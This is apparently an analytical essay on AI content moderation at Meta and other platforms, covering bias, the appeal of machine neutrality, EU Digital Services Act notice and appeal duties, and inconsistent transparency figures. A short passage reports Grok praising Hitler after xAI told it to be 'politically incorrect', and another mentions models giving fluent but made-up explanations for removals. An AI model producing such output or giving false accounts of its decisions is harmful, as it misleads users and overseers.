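Meta recognizes the problem and estimates precision separately for each type of harm when it counts wrongful removals. These estimates would be far more useful than the average for judging its AI.

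People outside Meta count differently. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). This count can rise because Meta removes more accounts or because more people know where to report a removal, and it does not show how many takedowns broke Meta's own rules. A group that thinks the rules are unfair would still object to takedowns that follow them.

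### Human bias and machine consistency

Human moderators make these value choices too, and they don't always apply them evenly. Justin Huang, a marketing professor at the University of Michigan, studied comment removals with two colleagues in more than a hundred Reddit communities. In an interview with Godfrey (2024), *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, he says moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics were opposed to their own, and that the bias is not limited to one side. These moderators are volunteers with little supervision, so the finding may not apply to paid reviewers who work from a detailed rulebook. University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) reports that the Queensland researchers recommend having "neutral arbiters" oversee important moderation tasks, but the Reddit finding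 suggests that neutral people may be hard to find.

Advice labeled as AI can reduce some human biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People who judged alone showed five biases toward the more powerful party. Suggestions labeled as coming from AI eased most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance from real moderators' judgments, so the improvement is evidence that good advice helps, and perhaps that the AI label does, but not that any actual AI is neutral.

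Consistency is the stronger argument for automation. Thousands of contractors will interpret a vague rule in different ways, and one contractor may interpret it differently at the end of a long shift. A single model with fixed instructions and a fixed threshold should treat similar posts much more alike. A platform can also extend it to many more languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

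Automation also makes bias easier to find, because a model can be tested more thoroughly than any human workforce. Civelli and colleagues could run the same 10,000 statements past hundreds of personas because fatigue and earlier answers don't affect a model's results. A platform could test its model with pairs of posts that are identical except for the party they attack, then correct the instructions and test again.

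But a model's mistakes are consistent too. A biased model affects every user whose posts it reviews, while a biased volunteer on Reddit affects one community. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed. If a platform trains a model on the rulings of moderators who lean one way, the model may apply their bias more consistently than they did.

Platforms can limit the damage by sending difficult cases to people, if they can tell which cases are difficult. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, compared 1,854 people with six AI models that reason in writing before they answer. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took about 31% longer to decide, and the models wrote 51% to 306%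 more reasoning.

Long reasoning by a model could therefore be a sign that a case needs a human reviewer, but it is better at identifying difficult types of case than difficult individual posts. People's response times and the length of the models' reasoning were closely correlated when averaged over each combination of slurs (0.85 to 0.93), but only weakly correlated for single decisions (0.15 to 0.19). A platform that relied on reasoning length alone would send human reviewers many easy posts and let the AI decide many hard ones.

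## Does a machine's apparent neutrality hide those choices?

When Meta removes a joke as hate speech, a notice that credits "our technology" leaves out the people who chose the rule, the model and the threshold. Critics of automated moderation think the omission helps platforms, because it makes a political decision look like a measurement. No single writer puts the argument in exactly this form, but the steps are:

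1. People who dislike a decision often suspect whoever made it of favoring the other side. Attributing the decision to a machine weakens the suspicion, so they resist less, as partisans did in some of the fact-checking experiments.
2. In contested cases, people mostly disagree about the rule, for example whether to ban a word or which movements to treat as dangerous.
3. An AI label gives people information about how a platform applied its rule, and none about whether the rule is right.
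4. So if the label makes a critic of the rule more willing to accept a removal, the platform has won acceptance that the label gave her no reason to grant.

The last step needs a qualification because the label can also give people a good reason to object less. Suppose a user thinks a removal is justified only if the rule is right and the platform applied it fairly, and treats these as separate questions. Suppose she also thinks a human reviewer has a 70% chance of applying the rule fairly and an AI has a 95% chance.

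| User | Confidence that the rule is right | Confidence in a removal by a human | Confidence in a removal by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic of the rule | 30% | 0.30 × 0.70 = 21% | 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% |
| Supporter of the rule | 90% | 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |

Learning that nobody singled her out justifies a 7.5-point increase in the critic's acceptance. But she has only 30% confidence in the rule itself, so any acceptance above 30% would be undeserved even if enforcement were perfect. A label that works as honest evidence should also raise acceptance much more among the rule's supporters than among its critics, so a label that mainly softened critics would be suspicious.

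### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument comes from the historian Theodore Porter's 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), which restates the case, argues that officials turn to impersonal rules and calculation when other people don't trust their judgment. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. Electricity companies and railroads, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, attacked the Corps's figures, and the engineers had to explain their methods in increasing detail.

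When the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, a presidential directive said the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits should decide. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. The calculations did not settle what to count. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the public dispute lasted more than a decade. Similarly, when two moderation models classify the same slur differently, their outputs do not settle what should count as a violation.

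Porter's experts still use judgment, but their routines make it hard to see. He describes the economists' influence as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that others let them influence important decisions because they seem only to follow rules. Platforms also have trouble justifying their authority. Nobody elected Meta to police speech, and both American parties accuse it of bias. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited AI dozens of times in testimony to Congress as the future solution to Facebook's political problems.

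*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) warns that automation can "depoliticise" moderation, so that people stop noticing that anyone made a political choice. For instance, Facebook could boast of proactively removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda without addressing who counts as a terrorist. The company reported these figures only for al-Qaeda and ISIS. Email spam filters now work so well that hardly anyone asks what should count as an unwanted message, and Gorwa and colleagues fear the same could happen with hate speech.

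They argue that better accuracy would make this worse. Facebook once wrote hate speech rules meant to treat all racial categories equally, but the rules gave no protection to sub-categories such as "black children". A perfectly accurate system would have left those groups unprotected every time.

Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar, questions the decision to automate moderation at all. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), he observes that people often justify automation as a necessary response to the size of the platforms, but argues that even if it worked, "it is not clear that we should" use it. Size does limit the alternatives, which is a reason to have a machine apply a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is good or that a machine should also decide the hardest cases.

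### Three replies

Consistent enforcement is valuable even when the rule is mediocre, and an AI label may be an accurate sign of it. Porter uses taxes as an example. Officials with complete discretion might in principle set fairer bills than the tax code does, but bills would vary from place to place and taxpayers would soon suspect officials of abusing their power, so almost everyone prefers rigid rules. A user could reasonably prefer a ban on slurs that she thinks too broad to decisions that depend on a reviewer's mood.

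Applying a rule consistently avoids favoritism, but the rule can still affect one side more than the other. Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?*, reviewed eight years of studies for Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group preparing to answer a government inquiry into platform censorship. She found little evidence that platforms single out conservatives. In one study, accounts that seemed to support Trump were more likely to be suspended than accounts that seemed to support Biden, but they also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when all-Republican groups judged the quality.

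Even-handed enforcement should reassure a conservative who suspected the platform of targeting people like him, but it won't satisfy one who objects to the standard. During the pandemic, most platforms judged posts against authorities they had selected, such as the World Health Organization. That choice was defensible, but a person who distrusts the WHO is disputing the choice, and applying the standard evenly gives him no new reason to accept it.

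Using a machine doesn't guarantee even-handedness either. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified only 19.2% of "far left" content and 2.0% of "far right" content. Classifying articles is quite different from enforcing a policy, but a moderation system with such lopsided errors would get one side wrong more often, even though it put everyone through the same procedure.

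A defender of automation can also point out that human moderators apply rules written in private. The contractors who enforced a ban on slurs did not write it either, so "our team removed this" would hide the same choices. Gorwa and colleagues accept that moderation was famously secretive before AI, but they argue that journalists, researchers and activists had forced some improvements, such as the publication of Facebook's rules and a formal appeals process. They warn that automation could reverse these improvements.

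So far, the apparent neutrality of machines has not made the public lose interest in the choices behind them. Since 2025, the politics of AI have become much more visible, with an American executive order against "woke AI" and constant arguments about chatbots' political leanings. Meta's written rules are still public. The prediction that people would lose interest seems to hold up better for less visible choices. Politicians argue much more about what chatbots say about abortion than about the threshold at which a classifier hides a post.

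The third reply weakens the argument most. If an AI label hardly raises acceptance, platforms can gain little undeserved acceptance by using one. In the experiments on removals, the AI label mostly made little difference or did worse than a human label, and in Pan's study it did not bring the two sides of a dispute closer together.

Almost all the evidence that AI labels reduce partisans' resistance to decisions they dislike comes from fact-checks, where the argument that apparent neutrality hides choices is weakest. Whether gun ownership fell in Kentucky is a question of fact, and a reliable checker gives readers a reason to believe the answer even if they dislike it. The argument is strongest for removals under a disputed rule, but nobody has clearly shown that AI labels reduce resistance in those cases.

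### Does the public see AI as neutral?

Many Americans who read chatbots' answers about politics see a slant in them, contrary to the argument's further assumption that people think machines take no side. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, then asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats did so for seven of the eight.

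Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports ratings of answers shown without names, so the raters were reacting to the text and not to a company's reputation. An answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba said that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and left out victims' families and deterrence. Raters thought it leaned left. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent, and people rated them as less biased and higher in quality.

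A moderator has fewer ways to look neutral than a chatbot. A chatbot can set out both sides of the death penalty debate, but a moderator usually has to leave a post up or take it down. Hall also warns that neutral answers can be slanted toward the status quo.

Users who see a label on a removal notice have no reasoning to judge, so whether they expect bias beforehand matters more than whether they notice it in an answer. People are less decided about whether to expect it. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews with people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly, found them divided between those who worry about bias and those who think chatbots have less of it than other sources. One American said chatbots "don't have an opinion", and an Indian interviewee called them "nothing but a library". The argument that apparent neutrality hides choices is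 about people who see chatbots this way, though interviews can't show how many there are.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when that belief weakens. Between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief, on topics such as rent control and trade deficits, with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. One version added facts about the political activity of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

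Without a warning, agreement with the original belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86:

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 28% less persuasion

The milder warning cut persuasion by 23%. With the stronger warning, the share of participants who completely changed their minds fell from 34.4% to 22.1%, and participants wrote more and argued more. A general caution that AI systems can be biased, similar to the disclaimers companies already use, had no detectable effect.

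Apparent neutrality helps a machine persuade people, but a one-paragraph warning can make them doubt that neutrality. Most of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained after the warning, presumably because much of it came from the chatbot's arguments. A one-line removal notice has no arguments to support it. Most participants who saw no warning had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them.

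Opinions of AI are increasingly divided by party. In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 people, reported in Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher, according to Axios (2026). In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) measures net trust in ten AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who don't. The average among Democrats fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while the average among Republicans stayed near 18.

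The same report suggests that a platform's own AI starts at a disadvantage. In May 2026, Americans gave social media platforms a net score of −23 for using AI responsibly, compared with −14 for AI companies. An "AI" label on a Facebook notice may therefore remind people that the AI is Facebook's. If trust in AI keeps dividing by party, the label could also reassure Republicans and make Democrats wary, which an apolitical moderator should not do.

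### Grok's changes of politics

Grok is a clear case of an owner, xAI, publicly changing a chatbot's politics. In early July 2025, after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the instruction. A New York Times analysis, summarized by The Decoder, found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions tested, though its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. Most of the changes were simple edits to Grok's instructions.

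Raters who didn't know which chatbot they were reading noticed little of this. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*, on freesystems, that when he and his colleagues repeated their study with models released by late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok's answers the most left-leaning of all the major models. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta.) Both results can be true because a model can move right and still be left of its rivals, especially on the questions Hall chose. In a Washington Post test described by Digital Trends, Grok produced more right-leaning responses than the other bots tested, but still made left-leaning arguments more often.

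Partisan differences in who asks Grok for fact-checks, and in who believes them once they know the source, match Grok's reputation more closely than they match these ratings. An AI's name can therefore mislead people, leading conservatives to accept a left-leaning answer and liberals to distrust it.

It is less clear whether the publicity reduced overall trust in Grok. Net trust in xAI fell by 5.5 points between April 2025 and April 2026, the largest fall among the ten brands Laughlin tracked. But trust in Perplexity fell by 5.4 points and in Meta AI by 5.0, without anything like the MechaHitler episode, and 80% of Americans had no opinion of xAI. Over the same period, Grok was at the center of a scandal about sexualized images of real people, which Lawfare calls its "most catastrophic harm yet". In Britain, YouGov scored Grok's brand at −17.8 after its controversies, against an industry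 average of −2.9. These figures don't separate anger about politics from anger about the images, or from opinions of Elon Musk, who founded xAI.

### Undeserved acceptance and missing blame

A machine's apparent neutrality could harm people by leading them to accept a rule they would otherwise contest, or by leaving them with nobody to hold responsible when they object.

Little direct evidence shows that AI labels lead people to accept moderation decisions more than they should. To show this, researchers would have to ask people separately about a rule and its enforcement, and find that an AI label raised acceptance more than their confidence in the rule justified. They would also want to see the effect shrink once people learned who wrote the rule. The closest findings are that AI labels sometimes narrow the partisan gap over fact-checks and that chatbots are less persuasive when people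 suspect them of bias. These findings show that apparent neutrality could have this effect.

There is somewhat more evidence for the worry that no one gets blamed when a machine decides. Ozanne measured this directly, and participants saw an AI moderator as less accountable. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares corrections that people made by calling on Grok with corrections they wrote themselves, across five heated subjects. The direct corrections often drew personal insults, and those made through Grok drew none. The researchers suggest that Grok may redistribute responsibility, but say they don't claim it prevents hostility. People who tag Grok may also differ from people who write their own corrections.

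Whoever made the correction benefits from fewer insults, and so would a contractor whose name might otherwise appear on a removal notice. It is harmful if the people who wrote the rule also escape criticism. They have not escaped it in the best-known failures. xAI had to apologize for Grok, and users who think Meta's AI deletes too much blame Meta. It is unknown whether rule-writers escape criticism after ordinary wrongful removals, which newspapers don't report.

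The two harms also limit each other, since someone who feels nobody is answerable for a decision is unlikely to accept it too easily. But she may still complain about the wrong thing. A user who blames the AI for deleting her joke will probably ask for a more accurate AI, but if the rule bans a word in her joke outright, a more accurate AI would delete the joke again.

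## What must platforms already tell users about automated decisions?

A user who blames the AI for deleting her joke may be relying on a notice that mentioned little besides the AI. In the European Union, the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), or DSA, sets a minimum for what that notice must contain. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024 and covers services that host posts from people in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters.

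### Four duties in the DSA

Under Article 14, a platform's terms and conditions must explain in plain language how it moderates content, including its use of algorithmic decision-making and human review. The platform must enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. It is largely free to choose those rules, and could ban a slur outright, for instance, as long as its terms made this clear.

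Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. For automated moderation, the report must give the tools' purposes, the safeguards, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or term the user broke and how, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the post or deciding what to do with it. Hiding a post in the EU without telling the user is therefore illegal, unless the post is bulk commercial spam.

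Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. People who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the right to a review is more balanced between posters and reporters in the EU than in Meta's announcement of its new AI systems.

### Does a person have to read the complaint?

Qualified staff must supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum on constitutional law, argues that this wording could allow staff to supervise from a distance without examining every complaint, so users may not have a right to a human reviewer.

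Suppose a language model decides 1,000 complaints and a qualified employee checks 50 of them. On the looser reading, the employee is supervising all 1,000 decisions, but on the stricter one, the model alone decided the other 950, which the article forbids. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, supports the stricter reading by calling for human review where platforms use automated means, but recitals aren't binding on their own. Which reading prevails will affect many people if Meta's language models take over complaints in the EU, as they have taken over other requests for human review.

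Enforcement has so far dealt with the more basic question of whether users can explain their appeals. In preliminary findings in October 2025, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, objected that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not add explanations or evidence, as EUbusiness reported. On 30 November 2026, it made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will get a text box to explain their appeal and can attach up to three files. The text box may matter more than anything in the notice to someone who has reclaimed a slur, because it is their first chance to tell the platform that they belong to the group it targets.

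Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, reported that from April 2025 to March 2026, in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content it needed for its review.

The European Commission opened an evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026, covering complaint handling among other things. It aims to finish by November 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, 2026).

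### What a typical notice leaves out

Suppose the person who wrote the slur post lives in Dublin. The notice might read like this invented example:

> We removed your post because it breaks our rules on hateful conduct, which do not allow slurs. Our technology found the post and made this decision. The removal is permanent and applies across the EU. You can ask us within six months to review it, or take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body or a court.

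The notice touches on nearly everything in Article 17, although a strict regulator might want a fuller explanation of why this particular post broke the rule. The user learns that a machine decided and that the rule concerns slurs. The table shows what else she might want to know.

| Her question | In the notice? | Elsewhere under the DSA? |
|---|---|---|
| Did software make the decision? | Yes | The terms describe the tools in general |
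| Which rule did I break? | Yes, by topic | The terms contain the full rule |
| Who wrote the rule, and why does it cover my use of the word? | No | Articles 14 to 20 don't require it |
| How sure was the system, and how sure did it have to be? | No | Articles 14 to 20 don't require it |
| How often is it wrong about posts like mine? | No | Only broad averages in the platform's report |
| Will a person read my complaint? | No | Qualified staff must supervise |

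The DSA requires platforms to disclose that they used automation, but not most of the value judgments people made in setting it up.

The law requires a statement that is "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but it sets no benchmark. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) notes that this leaves regulated companies to decide how much detail to give. It cites earlier research which found that the explanations were often formulaic and machine-generated, and that nearly half of the platforms examined gave no meaningful information beyond a mandatory category.

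That category is one of 17 that platforms can choose from for the copy of each statement they must send to a public database. Ranucci and colleagues compared the list with the terms of 31 large services. They used GPT-4.1 to sort passages, but it agreed poorly with a human reader, so their strongest point is about the list itself. It includes the option "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Anything a platform's terms forbid fits this vague option, so when a moderator is choosing between it and "illegal or harmful speech", both are often accurate. The "other violation" option requires no further explanation, and it is the most frequently reported category in the database.

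### How much moderation do platforms report as automated?

The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recently showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. The 43% figure is not very informative about social media because Google Shopping alone files the large majority of statements, nearly all of them about product listings, according to Maynard's calculation in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*.

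*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) has the latest detailed figures by platform. It analyzes all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025 and compares them with the platforms' own reports for the same months.

| Platform | Statements filed | Automation according to the statements | What doesn't fit |
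|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | No decision fully automated | Meta's own report describes extensive automated moderation |
| Instagram | 53 million | No decision fully automated | Same as Facebook |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Little; its own report gives a similar share |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partly automated, with no automated detection | Its own report puts fully automated moderation very high |
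| X | 0.2 million | Almost none | Decisions came the same day as the posts, implausibly fast for manual work |

YouTube and LinkedIn also reported far more automation in their own reports than in their statements.

A Facebook user might conclude from these statements that a person was involved in every removal. Meta could perhaps defend the label on the grounds that people wrote the rules and checked the models, but by that standard no decision would be fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to platforms interpreting "solely", "partially" and "not automated" differently, and they want the Commission to define the terms more explicitly. Researchers carefully control the source label in experiments, but in practice each company defines it for itself.

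X files statements only about illegal content. Its report lists 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative against posts that broke its terms, none of which appear in the database. YouTube reported 30 million such actions against users' content, but only about 170,000 appear in the database. Missing entries prevent outsiders from checking whether users were notified, though users may still have received notice, since the database holds copies. Platforms are also supposed to file without undue delay. X's median delay was 31 days and TikTok's was 18.

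### What the accuracy figures mean

The platforms' reports for that half-year were the first to use common templates, with figures for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught). Most of the figures are very high. YouTube's systems, for example, were 98.9% accurate on users' content, but their recall was 0.15%, which means they caught between one and two violations in every thousand.

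Both can be true if violations are rare. For every post that breaks a rule, a system misses (1 − recall) posts, and it wrongly flags recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision harmless ones. If all three figures describe the same sample, the share of violations in that sample is therefore

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For YouTube, this gives

0.0108 ÷ [0.9985 + 0.0015 × 0.158] = 0.0108, or about 1%

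A system that flagged nothing would therefore have been about as accurate. The same calculation for other platforms gives very different samples:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
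| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

TikTok's figures make sense only if nearly everything it tested broke a rule. It may have tested posts its systems had already flagged, in which case its recall can't be the share of all violations on TikTok that it catches. Snapchat's three numbers can't all come from one sample. Facebook seems less accurate than its rivals at catching violations, but it may have used a more demanding test. A user who compared these figures would learn almost nothing about which platform's AI is most likely to delete her post by mistake.

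The breakdown by language is even less complete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. Even complete figures would not separate hate speech from spam, so they could not show how often a system misjudges reclaimed slurs in a language such as Maltese.

### What other laws add

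The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows them, people usually have the right to obtain human intervention, give their side, contest the result and receive meaningful information about the logic involved. This could give users more than a DSA notice does. Deleting one joke probably isn't significant enough to qualify, but closing an account that someone earns a living from is a much stronger case. These protections may change, because the Commission proposed amending EU data and privacy law in November 2025.

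*Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation.

American federal law doesn't generally require platforms to tell users why they removed a post or whether software made the decision. Copyright is a partial exception, because platforms that want protection from lawsuits must notify users whose material they take down after a complaint and let them contest it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but doesn't require them to explain the decision to the person who posted the images.

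Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that required large platforms to explain removals. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws are constitutional. An American platform may therefore say nothing about automation, but if it falsely claims that a person reviewed a post, it could face a complaint for deceiving consumers.

### What the Oversight Board and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want

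The Oversight Board has not yet said what a notice about a language model's decision should contain. In October 2026 it announced that it would issue guidance for the whole industry, not just Meta, and asked for evidence on how to route hard cases to people, how to audit the systems, and how they perform on images, video and less common languages. The Board also warned of built-in bias, made-up output, and trouble with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and it questioned whether the systems would protect human rights in a crisis. Made-up output matters especially for notices, because a model could give the user a fluent explanation that had little to do with why the content was removed.

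The Electronic Frontier Foundation is more definite. In July 2026, York and McSherry published eight recommendations for the group, drawing partly on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards that civil society organizations relaunched in 2021. Companies should:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- be open about when and how they use it
- audit their systems regularly for bias, especially in less common languages and conflict zones
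- let users appeal and provide context, with prompt decisions by human moderators
- assess the effect of their moderation on human rights and publish the results
- hold outside vendors to the same principles

The other two recommendations are that governments should not pass laws that in effect force platforms to automate, and should not dictate design choices to favor or disfavor particular speech.

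The demand for openness about automation largely repeats what the DSA already requires. The demand on appeals goes further, because it would have a person decide each one, which would end the argument over Article 20. That would be expensive at Meta's scale, and Meta could reply that its AI now makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers. York and McSherry's best answer is the record in particular languages. They cite internal Meta documents, made public when the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked them, which say that software meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Presumably this means that 77% of its deletions were wrong, not that it deleted 77% of all peaceful posts in Arabic. The figure predates language models and can't show how well today's systems read Arabic, but an overall accuracy of 99% can conceal an error rate like this in one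 language.

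## What should a notice say when AI enforces a disputed rule?

When a platform discloses that an AI removed a post, it may lose some of the user's trust, as happened with the ambiguous comments in Ozanne's experiment. "Our team reviewed your post" is a lie if nobody did. "We removed your post" is true, but it is still misleading if the platform chose those words because users would object to the fuller version. In the EU, Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to disclose automation. Elsewhere, the more trust a platform would lose by disclosing the AI's role, the more tempted it will be to hide it.

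### What honesty costs

Much of the relevant research is about news articles. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviews 47 studies from 2018 to 2026 of how people react to AI in journalism. It separates studies of authorship, which compare news by an AI with news by a journalist, from studies of disclosure, which test an explicit label or statement that AI was involved. Only ten studies dealt with disclosure, and few of those gave a usable result.

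| What the studies tested | Usable results | Higher with AI | No difference | Mixed | Lower with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, effect on credibility | 28 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Authorship, effect on trust | 15 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Disclosure, effect on credibility | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Disclosure, effect on trust | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No disclosure study found a clear loss, but eight results are too few to rule one out. The authorship studies are less reassuring. AI authorship raised credibility about as often as it lowered it, but it lowered trust in four studies and never clearly raised it. Licenji and Hoxha suggest that readers can find an article accurate and still not want a machine to be responsible for journalism. Ozanne's participants reacted similarly to the AI moderator.

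*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the size of any loss. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

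A platform deciding whether to mention AI should look at the comparison with no label. The AI label changed the message's effect by +0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to +1.96. Even at the bad end of that interval, the loss would be modest:

1.73 ÷ 9.74 = 18% of the persuasive effect

The AI label did slightly worse than the human label (−1.04 points), but that difference could be due to chance. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

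These results probably understate how much disclosing AI would weaken a notice about a disputed removal. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had strong views, and nobody in their experiment had lost anything. In the debates about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, where people did have strong views, the same model was about half as persuasive when participants knew it was an AI.

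How a platform describes the AI's role may matter more than whether it mentions AI. Licenji and Hoxha found that people were more likely to be skeptical when a disclosure implied full automation without human oversight. Altay and Gilardi, cited by Gallegos and colleagues, found that people distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated, even true or human-written ones, because they assume that AI did everything. The bare label "AI" can therefore both reduce trust and mislead users, since in moderation humans wrote the rule and chose the system.

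### What a reason and an appeal add

In the ModerHate experiment, giving a specific reason improved perceived transparency more than the choice between a human and an algorithm did, while a bare link to the guidelines sometimes backfired. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) described a fictional loan-approval system to 267 people. They varied whether the system explained its decisions, whether a person could correct its mistakes, whether applicants could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. The paper came out in April 2023, so most or all of the data predate the spread of chatbots.

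Explanations made people feel better informed, and the right to contest made them think the procedure was fairer. There was no evidence that human oversight improved either judgment, or that the stakes mattered. Because explanations and appeals had different effects, a platform can't make up for a missing appeal by explaining more.

An appeal seems to reassure people less once they have lost. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reported a large online experiment that tested several ways to appeal unfavorable moderation decisions. According to Yurrita and colleagues, none of them made people see the decisions as fairer. The TikTok experiment in Indonesia and Pakistan found something similar. A right to contest an algorithm's decision lowered ratings among people who disliked the result. Yurrita's participants were judging a system from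 outside, and even they could rate it poorly on how well it let applicants have a say and influence the outcome.

Experience with real appeals may explain some of this cynicism. Carolina Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (2025) studied activists, sex workers, sex educators and others who had tried to recover posts or accounts on the two platforms, and found troubling loopholes in the automated appeals. A notice can offer an appeal that works badly, but most experiments can't detect this because their participants never use the appeal.

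Shim and Jhaver's flagging experiment tested a simpler addition, a box where people could explain their objection. The data were collected from 16 to 18 May 2024, when chatbots had been widely available for more than a year. Participants rated the form on a seven-point scale.

| Feature of the reporting form | What it changed | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box | Able to express objections fully | 4.94 | 5.67 |
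| Text box | Effort required | 3.66 | 3.86 |
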